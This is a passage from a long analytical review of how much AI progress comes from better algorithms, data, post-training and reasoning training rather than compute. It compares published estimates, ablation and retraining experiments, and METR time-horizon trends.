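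In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and estimated a gain of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. It is a personal judgement, and Ho warns that it could change from one day to the next. Ho compares, for example, GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year, near the bottom of the interval.

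Later figures from 2026 have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on government control of advanced AI, cites rates from 3-fold to 60-fold. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates and got 2.5-fold a year. The pooled figure is lower partly because it relies mainly on inference compute, the amount needed to run a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions. This fell 3.2-fold a year, judging by the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli notes that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

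| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 when recalculated |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across model families |
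| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Recent language models | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly inference | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The rows measure different things, so the rise from top to bottom doesn't show that progress sped up. But the share of progress credited to better methods depends heavily on which estimate is used. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, they supplied 30% of the growth in effective compute. If they cut it tenfold a year, they supplied 59%, and if fiftyfold, 71%. Ho's interval is therefore too wide to show whether compute or better methods contributed more in recent years.

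One large dataset points towards the low end of the estimates of progress from better methods for many tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2%. The limit kept advancing only in mathematical reasoning. If methods had been improving tenfold a year on all tasks, the limits should have risen on most of the tests, except where scores were already close to the maximum.

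### Differences between laboratories

The formula of Ho and colleagues treats every laboratory as having the same methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out one company having better algorithms than another, or than a university. Laboratories also test their methods in small experiments before deciding how far to scale up, so a method's unobserved quality can be correlated with the amount of compute or data used with it.

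The direction of the error depends on that correlation. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, low losses coincide with large datasets, and the fit attributes all of the improvement to data. This reduces the effect attributed to the passage of time, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods instead let a laboratory use less data, data appears to have little effect, and the estimate is too high. This could happen if a company only wants to have the best product and stops adding data once it is ahead.

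Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The usual method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much the laboratories' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill offers one clue to the direction of the error in estimates from the real records. Experiments that hold the method fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04 from their historical records. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and shrink the 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 to threefold. Compute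 would then account for nearly all the progress in language models.

Whitfill calls this a first pass, and there are good reasons not to accept the full correction. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap between the exponents and offered another explanation. Most of their models are fairly small, and at that size scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar improvements. The correction also implies progress of about 12% a year, or less than twofold over five years, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Still, Ho wrote in 2026 that the objection was potentially devastating.

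Differences between developers are large enough to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effect of scale from the effects of methods that all developers share and methods particular to one developer. Shared and developer-specific methods contributed about equally to gains in efficiency. Developers' own methods contributed more to smaller models that perform well for their compute than to progress at the frontier. If good methods are often used in models trained with little compute, the estimates would be too high, as Whitfill suspects.

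### Data and algorithms, date and scale

Statistical estimates could not separate better data from better algorithms even with perfect information about every laboratory, because cleaner text and training methods that help models learn more from each token both raise the same yearly multiplier.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes it even harder to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Analysts who count only the compute used to train the small model will find a saving of more than thirtyfold, but the method requires a larger model that has already been trained. The historical rates therefore can't show whether a forecaster who expected better data was closer to the truth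 than one who expected better algorithms.

The effects of date and scale are just as hard to separate, because compute budgets rose almost every year. Separating them requires models with unusual budgets for their time, such as a very large one built with 2013 methods or a tiny one built with the latest methods. The vision study's researchers said in a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that more such models would help substantially. Developers have little reason to build them, since techniques for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale.

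This leaves two explanations for the same records. Researchers may have found new improvements every year, or they may have found a few that help more as training compute grows, as some retraining experiments suggest. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted models left out of the fit almost as well as the main version did. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed gains were the same at every scale.

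If the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, a forecast that underestimated spending would also have underestimated algorithmic progress, and a halt in spending would slow that progress too. To test this, Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or a search for events that changed laboratories' compute but not their methods.

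## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with historical records by training the old and new methods themselves. They give both methods the same text, tune both with similar care and measure the compute each one uses, which removes differences between laboratories. But few groups can afford to repeat a large training run with one component removed, so these experiments mostly use models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

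### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes one component from a system to see how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of one in 200, but every version could reach it.

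The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW in place of plain gradient descent) gave a factor of 1.67, a better way of encoding the order of the tokens gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies during training made less than 5% difference.

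Gundlach and colleagues also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent network before 2017. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the same loss, whereas multiplying the gains from individual improvements predicts 21.7 times as much. Nearly all of this gap comes from refinements made after 2017. Putting the 2017 versions of four components back into the modern transformer raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, while the individual gains predict a factor of 3.55.

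Their explanation is that components work best with others of their own generation. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, and it is uncertain because a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain at this size, even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test. Ho and colleagues statistically inferred a 22,000-fold gain from historical records, which is about 290 times as large. Either that estimate is far too high, or some inventions help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

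### Recurrent networks against transformers

To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Every model read 40 tokens of web text per weight. They tuned the size of the weight adjustments separately for each type of network and used LSTMs with one layer, because two layers did worse. For each type, they fitted the formula

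L − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on this text. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The small difference between 0.093 and 0.067 compounds as compute grows. To match a transformer that gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about 24 times more, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Over the short range that the experiments measured directly, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

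A gain that changes with the amount of compute is scale-dependent. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements made after 2017 give about the same gain at any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found the same for the choice between AdamW and plain gradient descent.

According to the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as slightly more than earlier estimates. They cite a 60-fold gain from Ho and colleagues, which is much higher than the sevenfold gain quoted earlier from that study. A 77-fold gain is 1.9 orders of magnitude, while a 2012 forecaster using Grace's ratio would have allowed for 0.75 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a decade.

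### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the extrapolated gain from the transformer is 352-fold.

They found one other scale-dependent improvement, a correction to the ratio of model size to data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model with about 5.4 times as many weights on only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and tokens should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Kaplan and colleagues had based their recommendation on smaller models and left some of the weights out of their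 count.

Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla scaling law, without training new models, to calculate how much extra compute the mistake required. It made almost no difference at 2017 compute budgets, but raised the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about sevenfold at 10<sup>23</sup>. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and then switched, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether this is true. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake survived for two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

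| Source of gain, relative to an LSTM | Factor at 2023 budgets | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.5 | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the statistical estimate of 22,000, but it covers about four-fifths of that estimate in orders of magnitude. The rest could come from better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small improvements, or from an error in the exponents. In the discussion under *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a coauthor of the paper warned against assuming that data fills the gap.

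### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 figures rely on extending its curve by nearly five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve has to be extended by about eight. If a transformer with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the right ratio of size to data is 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM, the LSTM would need 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match it, and the largest LSTM run used about 10<sup>17</sup>. Nobody knows whether an LSTM's loss would follow the same curve that far.

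Small errors in the exponents also have large effects on the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%, keeping the losses at 10<sup>16</sup> operations as measured. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing those losses, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though that test also changes the curves where there are real data. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in both tests.

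The paper's revisions show the same sensitivity. An earlier version put the total for 2023 at 6,930, about twice the current figure, and much of the commentary from early 2026 uses the older numbers. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. It calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that scale dependence might change with scale.

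Tuning could also bias the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve.

The LSTM is also an old reference point. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modern recurrent design, the xLSTM, reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. The 352-fold gain is a fair measure against the methods of 2012, but it overstates how far behind the field would have been in 2023 without the transformer, because researchers would presumably have kept improving recurrent networks.

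The evidence that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs is stronger than the evidence for how much faster. The transformer's advantage nearly quadrupled within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and an earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that transformers gain more from scale.

### The same models with two rates of progress

The two rates of progress given earlier for one series of transformers differ because the models' advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at a factor of two. Compute for these models grows 4.1-fold a year, so their advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year.

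Both rates are correct, but they apply to different starting points. The rate against the LSTM applies to a forecaster in 2012, who started from the recurrent network. A forecaster in 2018 already had the transformer. Extending the compute trend for transformers and then adding 63% a year for better algorithms would have counted the same gains twice.

Much of the measured progress also depended on growing compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the paper's older figures that the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The smaller gain is about half as large in orders of magnitude, and most of it comes from the transformer.

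The regular fall in the compute needed to reach a given loss could therefore come from one or two inventions and a steady rise in spending. In that case, a 2012 forecaster who expected many small improvements could have predicted the rate correctly but been wrong about its cause.

### Which methods need large training runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven inventions by whether they help at any size or mainly in large training runs. For the transformer, they used results that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 for full-sized translation systems, so they did not have to extrapolate. The smaller transformer beat a combination of several older models at English-to-German translation after training with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, 23 times fewer than the 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> used for the older models. At English-to-French translation,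 the larger transformer used 52 times less compute than another such combination with similar results. Both comparisons are generous to the transformer, because combining models multiplies the compute used. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold saving, somewhat below the 77-fold gain from the fitted curves.

They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without five of the inventions. The table gives each invention's compute-equivalent gain at two model sizes. A gain below one means the invention made training less efficient.

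| Method | About 50 million weights | About 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales numbers inside the network) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (marks the order of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (makes better use of a chip's fast memory) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory by sharing parts of the attention mechanism) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
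| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the last two methods as needing large compute, and both improved with model size. But neither produced a gain in these runs, so the claim that they help in large models rests on other people's results. The methods that are supposed to help at any size had a combined gain about half as big in the larger model as in the smaller one. It is hard to say whether this decline would continue, because the experiments used only two model sizes and stopped after a twelfth of the usual training.

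The results also conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who found that gains overlap when combined. In the smaller model, multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. The amount of overlap may therefore depend on which components are swapped, so a forecaster can't apply a standard discount when combining published improvements.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), an essay by one of the study's coauthors, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to methods that need large compute. That share seems to be calculated from the raw multiples. Multiplying the gains in the study's list and comparing the totals in orders of magnitude gives these methods a share of 86% to 89%. This is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, though the agreement is partly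 luck because the two lists differ.

The two teams disagree most about mixture-of-experts, a design that splits parts of the network into many experts and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model have many more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, based on published comparisons, while Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7- to 11-fold and classify it as scale-dependent. Forethought cites two more studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. It is sevenfold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations in one study and 20-fold at only 10<sup>20</sup> in the other. Replacing twofold with sevenfold would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, which is within a factor of two of the statistical estimate.

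Methods of this type are hard to recognise early. In the smallest comparison, an early-style transformer was only about six times as efficient as an LSTM, so a forecaster relying on that figure would have missed most of the transformer's later value. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can run a series of small experiments and extrapolate the trend. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can usually get.

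### Better text or better models

All of these experiments hold the training text fixed, so they can't measure the effect of better data. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Recent ones also learn from text that other models wrote, worked examples that companies pay doctors and scientists to write, and practice tasks that imitate real software. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

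Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are almost the same as those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it does far better on tests. Part of the difference must come from compute, because Qwen3 also learned from more text. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence and proposes training an old and a new method on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. Millidge would bet that the data matters more than the method.

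Two researchers ran essentially this experiment in September 2026, using the seven model recipes and seven text collections described earlier in the discussion of how drivers interact. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2, an open model, in 2025, and the text ranged from an open copy of the web pages used to train GPT-2 to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection from 2025. The researchers trained models at five budgets between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> operations, chose the best model size for each combination, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

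At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data produced a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of improvements in recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in orders of magnitude, data supplied 65% of the combined gain, so Millidge would have won the bet, at least for small models.

The two gains overlap more in compute than the 88% figure given earlier suggests, since that figure describes test scores. Updating both the recipe and the text from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold. The combined gain is about a third of that product, almost the same discount that Gundlach and colleagues found for their components.

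Several features of the experiment could make data look too important. A small model has little capacity, so learning from bad pages leaves less of it for good ones, while a large model can absorb more of both. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Developers of frontier models often use far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, because smaller models trained for longer are cheaper to run, and with a heavily filtered collection they would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times. Finally, many improvements to recipes are meant to keep large runs stable or handle long inputs, so they add nothing in a small model that processes short texts.

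The experiment's choice of data and tests, however, biases the result in the opposite direction. It left out text written by models, paid expert work and newly collected sources, which are the kinds of data Millidge stresses most. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on the older web pages, probably because the ten tests were in everyday English and drew on little of what the Pile contains.

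Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering matters less as compute grows. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text as needed. Filtering helped small models, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually reached their lowest loss on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, presumably because such pages still show which words occur together.

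Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would beat training on a moderately filtered version only at around 10<sup>30</sup> operations, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. This extrapolation is as long as the one for LSTMs and no more reliable. If it is roughly right, filtering has helped every model trained so far, though it would be wrong to assume that the 12-fold gain measured at 10<sup>19</sup> operations stays the same up to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

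The case for data and the case for the transformer are compatible, because they mostly cover different years and different measures. The transformer accounts for most of the gain over an LSTM in loss on a fixed sample of text, while data accounts for most of the gain over a 2019 transformer in test scores. Switching to educational or mathematical text can raise test scores a great deal but barely changes loss on a fixed sample. Epoch AI adds in an early-2026 essay that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, while scale-dependent inventions can't easily do so.

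In all three sets of experiments, changes made to the model since 2018 helped little at small scale. The total gain was 1.3- to 2.7-fold in one set, 1.8- to 3.5-fold in another and 3.7-fold in the third, although each set tested a different list of changes. None of these gains comes close to the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues found across all models.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

A public project called nanochat provides a check at a slightly larger scale. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, trained a nanochat model that slightly beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. The run took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, so the price had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

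*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source | Factor | Share in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend of 30% a year. The others are guesses that make the factors multiply to the 600-fold saving, so the split shows only that algorithms could have played a modest role. The guesses for data and algorithms multiply to 40, close to the 44 from the grid of recipes and text collections. The largest models in that grid used about a quarter of nanochat's compute.

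The figure in the last row can't grow much further. The run used 4.33 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which implies that its chips ran at about half their peak speed, so perfect software could at most halve the time at the same numerical precision. By early February, contributors to nanochat had cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, partly by switching to 8-bit numbers.

If data and algorithms overlap here as they did in the grid, their joint gain of 15, multiplied by 6 for hardware and 2.5 for software, gives only 225 and leaves a factor of 2.7 unexplained. Some of that may come from techniques newer than the recipes in the grid. Nanochat uses Muon, a recent replacement for AdamW, and a commenter on the essay estimates that Muon alone gives a factor of about two. The code is public, so anyone with a few hundred dollars could restore the old training text or optimizer and measure the difference.

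## Gains from human feedback, reasoning training and longer thinking

The retraining experiments compare models at the end of pre-training. Developers then train those models further, connect them to tools and let them work longer on each answer. These later steps usually take little extra training compute, so the same model often exists with and without them. Comparing the versions shows roughly what each step added.

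### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3 learned only to predict the next token. If a user typed a question, it might carry on with more questions, because many web pages consist of lists of questions. In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, in three steps:

1. People wrote about 13,000 examples of good responses to instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples.
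2. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and people ranked them. OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered more prompts, about 256,000 times in all. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited how much it could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

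The reward model gives each answer a score, r. It is trained on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>), so an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure took about 0.31% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3.

Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so pre-training GPT-3 took about 130 times as much compute.

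Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain at following instructions even higher, at more than 3,900. Fine-tuning on the written examples improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and reinforcement learning added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. They multiplied the two. (A footnote to the estimate multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520.)

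### Why a preference win is not a gain in ability

The third step trains the model to produce answers that human raters prefer, so a comparison based on those ratings favours the model. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3. Its largest gains were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on two summarising tasks. On all three, the small InstructGPT again beat the large GPT-3.

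Raters also liked GPT-3 much better when it had a suitable prompt. The prompt improved its rating more than a 130-fold increase in model size did, without changing its weights. GPT-3 therefore already had much of the ability, and the raters were partly judging how easily a user could access it.

A compute-equivalent gain can also be very large because extra compute raises the score only a little. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds s points to a test score, and a new technique adds Δ points, the technique's gain is 10<sup>Δ/s</sup>. A technique that adds 10 points has a gain of 10 if tenfold compute also adds 10 points, but 100,000 if tenfold compute adds only 2. Davidson and colleagues used a formula of this kind to estimate a gain of 1.2 million on a hard mathematics test for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific text. They thought some of the gains estimated this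 way were implausibly high.

RLHF made language models far more useful to ordinary people, which probably matters more than any test score. But the 3,900-fold figure can't be added to the pre-training gains, because it measures something else.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Davidson and colleagues sorted improvements made after pre-training into five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Scaffolding is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and passes information between the calls. The researchers relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small model with some technique beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum estimate of the gain.

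| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (examples that show their working) | About 9 on some mathematics tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
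| LATS (scaffolding that tries and tests many programs) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Six changes to AlphaCode's fine-tuning and choice of answers | About 6 on programming contests | 0.45% | Under 2 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

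Most gains in the survey were above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training. However, each technique helps with particular tasks, whereas more pre-training helps with almost everything. Researchers may also have chosen tests that favored the techniques they invented. The gains can also shrink as models improve. Davidson and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped newer models less, perhaps because those models had already learned to write out their reasoning.

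Several rows trade training compute for inference compute. The verifier saves a factor of 26 in training compute but uses 200 times as much compute to answer each question. In tests of AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind, a version with 300 million weights and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion weights and a thousand attempts. The smaller version used one-hundredth of the training compute but made 1,000 times as many attempts. In these two cases, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The trade makes much more sense for a hard problem that a user needs to solve once than for a chatbot that answers millions of people.

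### Reasoning training

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to work step by step, and reasoning training rewards steps that lead to the right answer, which pre-training does not specifically do. During reasoning training, the model writes several long attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The model gradually learns habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. No human has to judge the attempts, so developers can repeat this on as many problems as they can find or generate.

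Most of the techniques involved had been published by 2022. Davidson and colleagues describe a study from that year in which language models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, software ran the solutions, and the models trained on those that worked. A small model's score rose from 7.5% to 38.2% when it trained on a larger model's checked solutions, but only to 21.5% when it trained on unchecked ones.

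OpenAI's o1 applied reasoning training to a frontier model in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated the gain by comparing early reasoning models with the ordinary models they probably came from. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their pre-training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, the curve reached o1's score at about 9 times the compute used for GPT-4o.

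They repeated the calculation with two mathematics tests, other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Frontier training compute currently grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth. Yet the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

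Ho and Berg thought this gain was plausibly bigger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. It is bigger than the sevenfold estimate for the transformer, but not bigger than the 77-fold gain from the retraining experiments.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so it also allows a rough split between the gains from training and from thinking time. Ho and Berg found that each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about three. This split probably overstates training's share. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the training half includes some of the benefit of longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

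The pairs of models are also uncertain, because Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, and that o1 came from GPT-4o. The estimate could also be too low. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve includes gains from methods in the effect of compute. This makes the curve too steep, which leads to an underestimate of the extra compute needed to reach o1's score.

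About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Mathematics gained most, and creative writing and guessing a photograph's location gained very little. Test designers prefer questions with clear right answers, which also suit reasoning training best, so the average gain overstates the benefit for work in general.

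### A faster trend since 2024

A one-time tenfold gain would shift the trend in AI abilities upward without making it steeper. But several measures show a steeper trend starting around when reasoning models appeared.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each model:

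p = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person takes, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. That is growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Poleg's *Old/New*, which uses data up to April 2026, gives nearly the same doubling times for the first two periods, at 188 and 129 days.

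By then the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore added much longer tasks for its November update, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) describes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that, in the updated results, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

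The rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced and added tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although many of the models and tasks were the same. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Errors in these estimates seem to matter less for the trend than for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

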